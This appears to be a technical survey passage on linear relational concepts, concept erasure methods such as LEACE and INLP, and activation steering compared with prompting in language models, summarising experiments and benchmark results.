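To edit a subject, Hernandez and colleagues applied the inverse of a relation map to the difference between two objects. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, applied it to one object at a time. They call the resulting direction in the space of subject vectors a linear relational concept (LRC). Each LRC is for one pair of relation and object, such as "located in France".

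Inverting a relation map should favour directions that affect the model's answer, because the map comes from the model's derivatives. The more obvious method is to train a probe on the vectors of French and other cities, but a probe may rely on information that the model does not use when it answers. It may also need many examples, because the vectors have thousands of components.

### From "France" back to French cities

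The method has four steps:

1. Fit a relation map Ws + b to prompts such as "Paris is located in the country of", by averaging Jacobians as in the previous section. Chanin and colleagues used 20 prompts, spread as evenly as possible over the countries.
2. Compute a low-rank pseudo-inverse W⁺ from the 192 directions that W stretches most.
3. For each training prompt about a French city, take the object vector o that the model computes for "France", and calculate W⁺(o − b).
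4. Average the results and rescale the average to length 1.

The relation map's scale factor β drops out, because the last step removes any scaling.

Suppose the first component of a city's vector encodes its country and the second encodes its size. The training cities are Paris at (1, 4) and Bonn at (−1, 1). The matrix W multiplies the first component by 2 and the second by 0.01, and b is (1, 3).

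| | France (from Paris) | Germany (from Bonn) |
|---|---|---|
| Object vector o | (3, 3.04) | (−1, 3.01) |
| o − b | (2, 0.04) | (−2, 0.01) |
| Inverse that keeps one direction | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Full inverse | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) |

The full inverse returns Paris and Bonn. In general, if the relation map were exact and invertible, a full inverse would return the average vector of the training cities, so mapping to the object and back would achieve nothing. Dropping the weak directions removes city size, because it has almost no effect on the model's answer.

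### Three changes to the relation map

Hernandez and colleagues judged a relation map by the token it predicts, so its output had to be a last-layer vector for the object's first token. An LRC only uses the map to get from the object back to the subject and never turns the map's output into a token, so Chanin and colleagues could make two changes.

The method averages the vectors of all the object's tokens, because a map that predicts only the first token can't distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton". Rohweder and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the universities and 61 per cent of the mothers in the relations dataset share a first token with another object in the same relation.

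They also take the object vector from an earlier layer. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, their map runs from layer 17 to layer 21, and in GPT-J it runs from layer 14 to layer 20.

In the remaining change, which doesn't depend on inversion, Chanin and colleagues fit the map only to prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model completes "Paris is in" with "Japan", its vector for Paris probably doesn't contain the concept they are looking for.

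### Classifying and editing

The method classifies a subject with vector a by calculating the inner product v·a for each object's direction v and predicting the object with the highest value. For Berlin, at (−1, 5), the inverted directions give −1 for France and 1 for Germany, so the method correctly predicts Germany. If we instead use the training cities' own vectors, rescaled to length 1, France scores 4.61 and Germany 4.24. The method then wrongly predicts France because Berlin is large, like Paris.

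To make the model place Berlin in France, the experimenter subtracts the German direction and adds the French one:

h + β‖h‖(v_France − v_Germany)

Here h is the vector at the subject's last token, and β is now the strength of the edit, 0.075 for Llama 2 and 0.05 for GPT-J. Chanin and colleagues repeat the edit at every layer because later tokens could otherwise get the original country from a layer before the edit. The edits add up. At a strength of 0.075, the first edit moves Berlin to about (−0.24, 5). If the next layer changes nothing else, the second edit moves it to (0.52, 5), on the French side.

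### Results on Llama 2 and GPT-J

Chanin and colleagues used the dataset of 47 relations from the previous section. They compared LRCs with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate classes by the widest margin, and with the average subject vector for each object. An edit succeeds if it makes the new object more probable than the old one. For an object with several tokens, they used the probability of its least probable token. They averaged the scores over relations and over five random splits of the data, with half for training and half for testing.

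| Method | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 7B, causality | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC from the last layer and first token | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average subject vector | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The second row shows the results without the two changes to the object vector. The LRC then classifies Llama 2's subjects hardly better than the SVM does, but its edits work about as well as they do with the changes. The changes help Llama 2 more than GPT-J, probably because 28 per cent of Llama 2's test objects have more than one token, compared with 2 per cent of GPT-J's.

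The advantage in editing is statistically significant in every split for both models. The advantage in accuracy is significant in every split for Llama 2. For GPT-J, the LRC is significantly more accurate in one split, the SVM is in another, and the other three show no significant difference.

These significance tests weight every subject equally, whereas the table weights every relation equally. With equal weight per subject, GPT-J's accuracy averaged over the splits is 0.803 with LRCs and 0.798 with the SVM, so the gap shrinks from six points in the table to half a point. On Llama 2, it shrinks from eight points to about three. The gain in accuracy must therefore come mainly from relations with few subjects, which presumably also had few training examples. The gain in causality instead grows, from nine points to twelve on Llama 2 and from eight to fifteen on GPT-J.

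### Rank and layers

Both scores on Llama 2 peak when the inverse keeps about 200 of 4,096 directions, discarding more than 95 per cent of them. In the invented example, a full inverse merely brings back irrelevant facts about the training cities. With a real relation map, it also magnifies approximation errors, as it did in the edits by Hernandez and colleagues.

Choosing the subject layer involves a compromise between editing and classification. Chanin and colleagues tried layers 10 to 21 of Llama 2 and found that edits worked best with directions from the early layers, while classification accuracy kept rising up to layer 19. An early vector may not yet contain the fact needed for classification. They suggest combining directions from several layers but didn't test this.

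### One example with the same object

It seems natural to fit the map for "located in France" to French cities. Chanin and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with relation maps fitted to a single example:

| Example used for the relation map | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Same object as the concept | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Different object, same relation | 0.69 | 0.70 |

They write that they don't yet understand this result, but they suspect that a different object has a regularising effect, keeping the direction from fitting one example too closely.

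Part of the explanation may be algebraic. Let s₁ be the subject of the single example and o₁ its object vector. The map's shift is then b = o₁ − Ws₁, so the direction for an object o, before rescaling, is

W⁺(o − b) = W⁺(o − o₁) + W⁺Ws₁

The first term compares the new object's vector with that of the example's object. If both vectors come from the same prompt, they cancel, leaving the vector of one French city with its weak directions removed. If the objects differ, the term is not zero, and the inverse probably exaggerates it, because Jacobians understate the differences between subjects and inverting them has the opposite effect. Rohweder and colleagues saw a similar cancellation when they used their lens to compare French speakers only with other French speakers.

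This can't be the whole explanation, because the average subject vectors in the main test also involve no comparison between objects, yet they reached an accuracy of 0.70. However, many of them were averages over more than one example.

### How demanding the test was

Making the new object more probable than the old one is a much weaker standard than making it the model's top prediction, which Hernandez and colleagues required. An edit that lowers the probability of "Germany" from 0.6 to 0.001 and raises that of "France" to 0.002 counts as a success, even if the model then writes "Europe". An edit that destroyed the information about the country could also pass fairly often, since one of the two names has to end up ahead. GPT-J's 0.84 is therefore not comparable with the 81 per cent that Hernandez and colleagues reported for the same model.

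The baselines were also weaker than they might have been. Chanin and colleagues used an SVM with no constant term and rescaled its weights to length 1, so that every method supplied one unit-length direction per object. This makes the directions comparable, but an ordinary SVM can classify better by using a constant term and the length of its weights.

The averaging baseline rescales each class average separately before subtracting one from the other, so its edit differs in both direction and length from the difference of class means used in mean matching. In the invented example, the class means differ by (2, 3), but the rescaled averages differ by (0.95, 0.26). This is about half the length of the difference between the two inverted directions, so the edit is about half as large at the same strength β. Real subject vectors have a lot in common, which would shorten it further. Chanin and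 colleagues give one strength for each model rather than one for each method, so edits that were too small may partly explain the averaging baseline's low causality score.

The test needs at least one training example and one test example for each object, so it excludes relations in which every object has only one subject, such as countries and their capitals. This leaves 39 of the 47 relations. The results don't cover objects with only one subject, which include most company CEOs, one of the hardest cases for relation maps. The method also can't produce a direction for a country without an example of a city there, and it assumes that each subject has only one object, which is false of films with several genres.

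A correct answer doesn't prove that the model knows the fact. Chanin and colleagues give the example of "Sam Eastwood's father is named". GPT-J would answer "Clint Eastwood" for almost any invented Eastwood, so the prompt passes the filter for correct answers even though the vector for Sam Eastwood may contain nothing about his father. Rohweder and colleagues describe a related problem in Olmo-3-7B, where the surname can determine which person or thing the vector represents. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, their lens ranked the start of "whistleblowing" first, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work in that field.

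An LRC can find only what is in the subject's vector, which may not contain a fact even if the model knows it. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that attention sometimes brings a fact directly to the position where the model gives its answer. The review of earlier work in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms, spread over the subject, the relation and the last token.

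### Later tests

Work from 2026 suggests that the advantage over simple probes is real when labelled examples are scarce, but it is less clear that the inversion causes it.

The closest successor is *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), in which Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues used the same inversion to study hierarchies, such as Osaka in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia in Asia. They used a separate relation map for each level. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. An SVM can't predict a country it has never seen, so they let the SVM train on some of the test data. The table shows accuracy and then causality for Llama 3.1 8B.

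| Method | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation maps | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |
| SVM | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Average subject vector | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |

Inversion scored highest in every comparison, mostly by a wider margin than in the original study. It worked best at a similar rank, between about 150 and 250 in models with 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. However, Sakata and colleagues kept the weak criterion for a successful edit and the same kind of averaging baseline, and they report the settings at which their own method scored well. The edits were also less reliable on some other models. On Qwen3 14B, causality was only 0.12 for both research topics and organisms, although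 accuracy was 0.58 and 0.80 respectively. A direction that works well for detecting a concept may therefore still work poorly for editing it.

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, applied relation maps to models that answer questions about images. They ask, for instance, which word best describes the colour of an object, and compute the Jacobian of the model's answer vector with respect to the average vector of the image patches that show the object. Their method, DaP, uses this map without inverting it. To score "yellow", it maps the image's vector forward and takes the inner product with the vector w that the model uses to score that token. This amounts to using the direction Jᵀw, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian. The transpose multiplies each direction by the factor by which J stretches it, whereas the inverse divides by that factor. Weak directions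 therefore fade by themselves, and there is no rank to choose.

They also built a rank-128 inverted version in the style of Chanin and colleagues. The table gives each method's accuracy on Qwen3-VL-4B in choosing among four concepts, with 16 images per concept.

| Method | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 49.4% | 59.9% | 39.9% | 70.3% | 84.0% |
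| Trained linear probe | 55.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| Inverted map | 64.5% | 73.0% | 57.5% | 79.9% | 57.6% |
| DaP, not inverted | 72.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% | 84.9% | 78.7% |

The inverted map beat the trained probe on colour, material and shape, roughly matched it on activity, and did far worse on object names. de Senneville and colleagues explain that a probe with few labels picks up whatever is most prominent in the vector, which in an image is usually what the object is. A question about colour directs the Jacobian to a less prominent property. DaP, which needs no labels, beat the inverted map in all five categories. It can also read colours that were absent from the images used to fit it, which an LRC cannot do. The inverted version was their adaptation to a different kind of model, so the result doesn't show that LRCs on text would improve without the inversion, but it suggests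 that much of the benefit comes from the Jacobian.

Their steering test also avoids two weaknesses of the original one. It requires the new concept to become the model's top answer, and it gives the edits of all methods the same length, so the class-mean baseline is a true difference of means. With 16 images per concept, DaP changed the model's answer about colour in 83.5 per cent of cases. The trained probe changed it in 57.0 per cent and the difference of means in 39.8 per cent, although both used 256 images per concept. De Senneville and colleagues didn't steer with the inverted map, so we don't know whether LRCs would also pass this stricter test.

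A simple probe can do very well with thousands of examples. Valer and colleagues trained an SVM to predict Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to questions about the language, tense, subjectivity and truth of sentences, using more than 6,000 sentences for each question. The SVM's F1 scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, within 0.03 of their specially designed probe on every question. They didn't test inverted maps or edit the model, so their result covers only how well a probe predicts the model's answers.

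## What edited representations do to a model's output

The guarantees in the earlier sections apply when a classifier takes the edited vector directly as input. In a language model, later layers process the vector before the model produces a word. These layers are nonlinear and also use the vectors of other tokens.

### How an erased concept can return

Take the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) again, with the sign of x₁x₂ as the label. The class means are equal, so LEACE leaves the points unchanged. But a feed-forward block with two hidden units can compute

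relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(−x₁ − x₂)

which is 2 for both positive points and 0 for both negative ones. The class means differ after this block, so a linear classifier can now predict the label. Linear guardedness at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee it at the next.

Attention can also restore information that an edit erased. Suppose that in the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", we erase grammatical number from the vector at "cabinet" after layer 10. In layer 11, attention can copy information from the vector at "keys", which still encodes the plural, and the model can write "are" as before. Chanin and colleagues repeated their edits at every layer for a similar reason.

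Editing every token after layer 10 prevents later layers from recovering grammatical number from unedited tokens, because layer 11's only input is the output of layer 10. But the eraser must then work at every position, and "keys" may encode number in a different direction from "cabinet". Even if each vector on its own were independent of number, attention could recover number by combining two vectors, such as one that contains a random bit and one that records whether that bit matches the number.

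One can also change the model instead of improving the eraser. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrain models to name any unsafe concepts in a request before answering. This is meant to make harmfulness easier to erase linearly. They report that prompts designed to get around safety training then succeed less often.

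### Two outputs and many outputs

The simplest case is a single linear classifier that reads the edited vector. Suppose a company erases gender from biographies and trains a classifier to predict professions from the result. Could someone work out a person's gender from the predicted profession? In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the answer depends on how many professions the classifier can choose from. (A log-linear classifier computes linear scores and turns them into probabilities with a logistic or softmax function.)

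With two professions, the classifier predicts "nurse" if θ·x + φ is above zero and "surgeon" otherwise. Any rule that guesses gender from this prediction must assign a different gender to each profession or the same gender to both, so the guess is either a linear cut-off on x or a constant. If no linear cut-off on x helps to predict gender, the predicted profession can't help either.

The proof covers what Ravfogel and colleagues call discretized log-linear models, which output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of the cut-off the input falls. LEACE doesn't automatically meet the theorem's condition, because guarding against ordinary logistic classifiers isn't enough. In the earlier one-dimensional example, no logistic classifier could beat a constant prediction, but a simple threshold was right 95 per cent of the time.

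With more than two outputs, the argument fails even for simple data. One counterexample is a four-class classifier with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), applied to the four points above. At (1, 1) the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it chooses the first class. At each of the other points, it chooses the class for that point's quadrant. The positive points are in the first and third classes, so the chosen class reveals the label.

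Each of the four scores has the same average for positive and negative points, as linear guardedness requires. The information comes from choosing the largest score, a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the construction to any data that a set of dividing lines cuts into regions, provided the concept has only one value in each region.

A language model's output layer can recover an erased concept even though the layer is linear, because the model chooses the next token by comparing tens of thousands of scores. Earlier work had assumed that a linear layer couldn't do this. Even an edit to the last vector therefore doesn't guarantee that the text will be free of the concept.

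Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies with R-LACE, which trains a projection against a classifier. They then trained binary classifiers on 15 pairs of professions. The predicted professions revealed little about gender, though a binary classifier trained specifically to reveal gender recovered some of it. They also varied this adversarial classifier's number of outputs from 2 to 64, and with 4 to 8 outputs, its predictions revealed almost all the gender information.

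This is a worst case, because that classifier's outputs were arbitrary labels chosen to reveal gender. It shows that a softmax classifier can leak an erased concept, but doesn't measure how much an ordinary profession classifier with many classes would leak.

### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can restore a concept, an obvious response is to erase it again at every layer. *LEACE* introduces a procedure for this called concept scrubbing:

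1. Compute the vectors that enter the first layer for a large sample of tokens with known labels.
2. Fit a LEACE map to these vectors and apply it to them.
3. Run the layer on the edited vectors to get the inputs to the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, saving the map for each one.

The order matters because each edit changes the input to later layers. If we fitted all the maps to the original model and then applied them together, the map at layer 2 would remove the direction in which the original class means differ. After the edit at layer 1, the means at layer 2 may differ in another direction, which that map would leave in place.

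Storing the vectors of all the tokens between layers took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments. Recomputing them from the start for each layer avoids that storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Before using scrubbing to test how much language models rely on part of speech, Belrose and colleagues erased it from BERT one layer at a time. Erasing it with LEACE changed the model's predictions of missing words only mildly at any layer up to the eighth, and harmed them most at layer 11. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Probes predict part of speech best at layers earlier than the eleventh, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read need not be the layer where erasing it matters most.

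Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on three LLaMA models and four Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. They used a tagging program to label parts of speech in the text, fitted the maps on about 4.2 million tokens, and measured the loss on another 4.2 million. In these models, each block reads a normalised copy of the running vector and adds its output to the original. Belrose and colleagues edited only the normalised copy. The original can still contain part-of-speech information when it reaches the next block, so that block needs its own eraser.

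As a control, they deleted random directions at every layer, equal in number to the rank of the cross-covariance with the labels. They also ran the procedure with SAL, which uses orthogonal projection to delete the same number of directions as LEACE. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text; lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
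|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech with LEACE multiplied the loss by 2.5 to 5.6, while random erasure had almost no effect. Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

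### Use of a concept or damage to the model

A rise in loss has at least two possible causes. The model may have needed the concept, or the edit may have produced vectors that later layers can't process properly. The comparison with SAL shows that the second cause is real. Both methods remove the same linear information, yet SAL raised the loss much more. Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. (Their version of SAL also has no shift to restore the overall mean, so some of the extra damage may come from that.)

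The same reasoning applies to LEACE, since another edit might remove the concept with even less damage. Three of the Pythia models had a higher loss after LEACE than the predictor that ignores context. Losing grammatical information shouldn't make a model worse than a table of token frequencies, so the edited vectors must have disrupted these models in some other way. The LLaMA results are more convincing evidence that a model uses the concept, because the LLaMA models' loss stayed about one bit below that of the context-free predictor.

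Random erasure is a weak control for this kind of damage because it matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change. The vectors in LLaMA 7B have 4,096 components, so 17 random directions contain on average about 0.4 per cent of the total variance. The directions that separate nouns, verbs and punctuation probably contain much more. A closer control would delete directions that contain as much variance but are unrelated to part of speech.

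LEACE also moves the vectors for nouns and verbs to a common mean, in a region where the model may have produced no vectors during training. Avitan and colleagues designed MANCE to avoid moving vectors into such regions, but they tested its edits with probes.

A small rise in loss is also poor evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. A model might, for example, use nonlinear information about part of speech that LEACE doesn't remove. In the four-point example, LEACE changes nothing, so the loss wouldn't rise at all, even if the model depended entirely on the label.

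Swapping one value of a concept for another would be more informative than deleting it. If moving a noun's vector to where verbs usually lie made the model continue the sentence as it does after a verb, damage alone would be unlikely to explain the change. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts, using behavioural measures that show whether the model changes as expected.

### When a probe learns the wrong feature

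An eraser can also delete something other than the intended concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP can do this even when some components of the vector encode only the concept, others encode only the main task, and the concept components alone are enough to predict the concept perfectly. This is because a probe may still use the task components.

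Suppose x₁ encodes the concept and x₂ the task, and the sign of each gives its label. The two labels agree in 80 per cent of the examples below. Kumar and colleagues study probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A probe that uses only x₁ has a margin of 1, while one that weights x₁ and x₂ equally has a margin of about 1.41, so a probe trained to maximise the margin uses both.

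| Original (x₁, x₂) | Share of examples | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| (3, −1) | 10% | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |
| (−3, 1) | 10% | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| (−1, −1) | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |

Suppose a task classifier uses only the sign of x₂. Before the edit, it is always right and does not use the concept. After one round of INLP, x₂ is zero for 80 per cent of the examples, so the classifier cannot tell their classes apart. Someone who saw its accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that it had relied on the concept.

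Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real classifiers. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of a concept, so that it would ignore the concept, then applied INLP without retraining. One task was to detect contradictions between sentences, with negation words such as "never" as the concept. Whenever negation and contradiction were associated in the data used for INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

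Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic test, the task was to detect number words and the concept to be removed was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80 per cent of cases. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP. Adversarial training, in which the model is trained to make a probe fail, also made a classifier that had ignored the concept start using it.

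These results are a serious problem for amnesic probing with INLP. Belrose and colleagues accept the criticism and propose using LEACE instead, because it does less damage to the rest of the vector.

The example partly supports this reply. After LEACE, x₂ still has the right sign for every example. If all four points were equally common, so that task and concept were unrelated, LEACE would leave x₂ unchanged, while INLP would still set it to zero for half of the examples. But when the labels agree in 80 per cent of cases, LEACE reduces the size of x₂ to 0.4 where they agree and increases it to 1.6 where they don't, so the task classifier's scores now depend on the concept, although its decisions haven't changed.

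That side effect comes from the goal of equal means rather than from a badly trained probe. The goal conflicts with the task whenever the task and the concept are associated. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing any eraser by applying it to a classifier known not to use the concept and checking whether the classifier changes.

### Steering compared with prompting

The natural baseline for steering is prompting, or asking the model for what we want. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each model had to follow ordinary instructions while bringing a given concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency.

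The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

The table gives each method's overall steering score at one layer of each model, and its AUROC for detecting a concept in existing text, averaged over four layers. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. LoReFT trains a low-rank affine map on the representations, and ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to steer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in activations without labelled examples.

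| Method | Detection | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | – | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.108 |

The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered poorly. The linear probe detected concepts equally well and steered even worse.

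Like the difference of means, LoReFT is an affine edit, and it did about as well as prompting on the smaller model. The low score for the difference of means therefore doesn't show that affine edits are too simple. The two methods differ mainly in how they are fitted. LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues class as fine-tuning, is trained on the text the model should write, while the difference of means is computed from activations alone.

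Later work narrowed the gap. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports AxBench scores 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the difference of means. Prompting was still better on AxBench, but the covariance method beat it on truthfulness, personality traits and emotions in all three models tested. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs come close to LoRA when researchers use labelled data to choose and name the features, so the original SAE scores were low partly because the features were poorly labelled.

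*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network called FLAS to move each representation along a curved path that depends on the concept. The paper claims that FLAS is the first learned steering method to consistently beat prompting on AxBench. On concepts left out of training, it scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model. FLAS is nonlinear, so its results don't apply to affine maps.

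### Side effects

AxBench measures only part of what can go wrong. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, evaluated 23 methods, including FLAS, LoReFT, the difference of means, prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. They measured fluency and relevance, as well as knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests.

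The comparison covered a range of strengths rather than a single setting. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing greater side effects overall. On the 9B model, for example, a learned method called A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the 2-point scale, but its average normalised loss on the other measures was 0.12. Some methods do beat prompting on earlier benchmarks, so the result depends a good deal on what is measured.

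The conclusion depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the side effects into one number, and someone who cares only about mathematics or only about safety might rank the methods differently. Unlike a fixed prompt, steering has an adjustable strength, and it can make the model express a concept more strongly. Learned methods generally had fewer side effects for the same intended effect than methods computed directly from activations.

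Neither benchmark includes MiMiC or MidSteer, but Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested Linear-AcT, an affine transport method that Rodríguez had helped develop, in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They compared it with two methods that add vectors, with prompting and with LoRA, on three Qwen3 models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 3B.

The test of adding a concept covered 60 topics, with 1,000 short texts generated per topic for each method and model. When the steering methods succeeded, the text became noticeably less fluent and followed the prompt less well, partly because the models repeated themselves. Prompting and LoRA did better on this task, but steering did better than both at reducing toxicity. This may be because a prompt that asks for a topic gives the model something to write about, while a request to avoid toxic language has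 to compete with a prompt designed to provoke it.

Macocco and colleagues also found that perplexity is an unreliable measure of fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well. The share of distinct words in a text agreed better with the fluency ratings. The toxicity experiment with MiMiC measured fluency by perplexity, so its results call for caution. On 1,200 texts, the judge model that produced the ratings agreed well with human raters about whether the concept was present (kappa 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well about fluency (0.62) and following the instruction (0.46).

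### Other inputs, models and concepts

An average score can hide the fact that a method works perfectly on some inputs and fails on others. On the AxBench scale, a method that scores 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that always scores 1. Yang and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the effect of steering depends on the individual example and on the wording of the prompt.

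Yang and colleagues tested one kind of change by fixing the strength that worked best on English prompts and then using prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They define retention as

average improvement in the other four languages / improvement in English

where improvement means the rise in the overall score compared with the unsteered model. A method that gains 0.4 points in English and 0.3 in the other languages has a retention of 0.75. The concept often appeared as strongly as in English, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent. Someone who checked only for the concept would therefore miss most of the problem.

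Macocco and colleagues found that steering was far less effective on models trained to follow instructions than on the base versions of the same models. Published results for steering on base models may therefore overstate how well it works on the assistants people use. Among the Qwen3 models, steering also became less effective as model size increased.

Specific concepts are harder to steer than broad ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control of personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Steering sometimes matched or beat prompting at the coarsest level. It did worse than prompting at the two finer levels, and the gap grew with the level of detail, while the combined score for prompting stayed at about 3.0 throughout. Many AxBench concepts are quite specific, which may partly explain why prompting did so well there.

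Results can also depend on the examples used to fit the edit. Yang and colleagues measured how much of a method's improvement remains with fewer examples, and how much the improvement varies between training sets of the same size. The methods differed sharply in how many examples they needed, so a ranking based on the full 72 pairs of answers per concept may not hold with only a handful.
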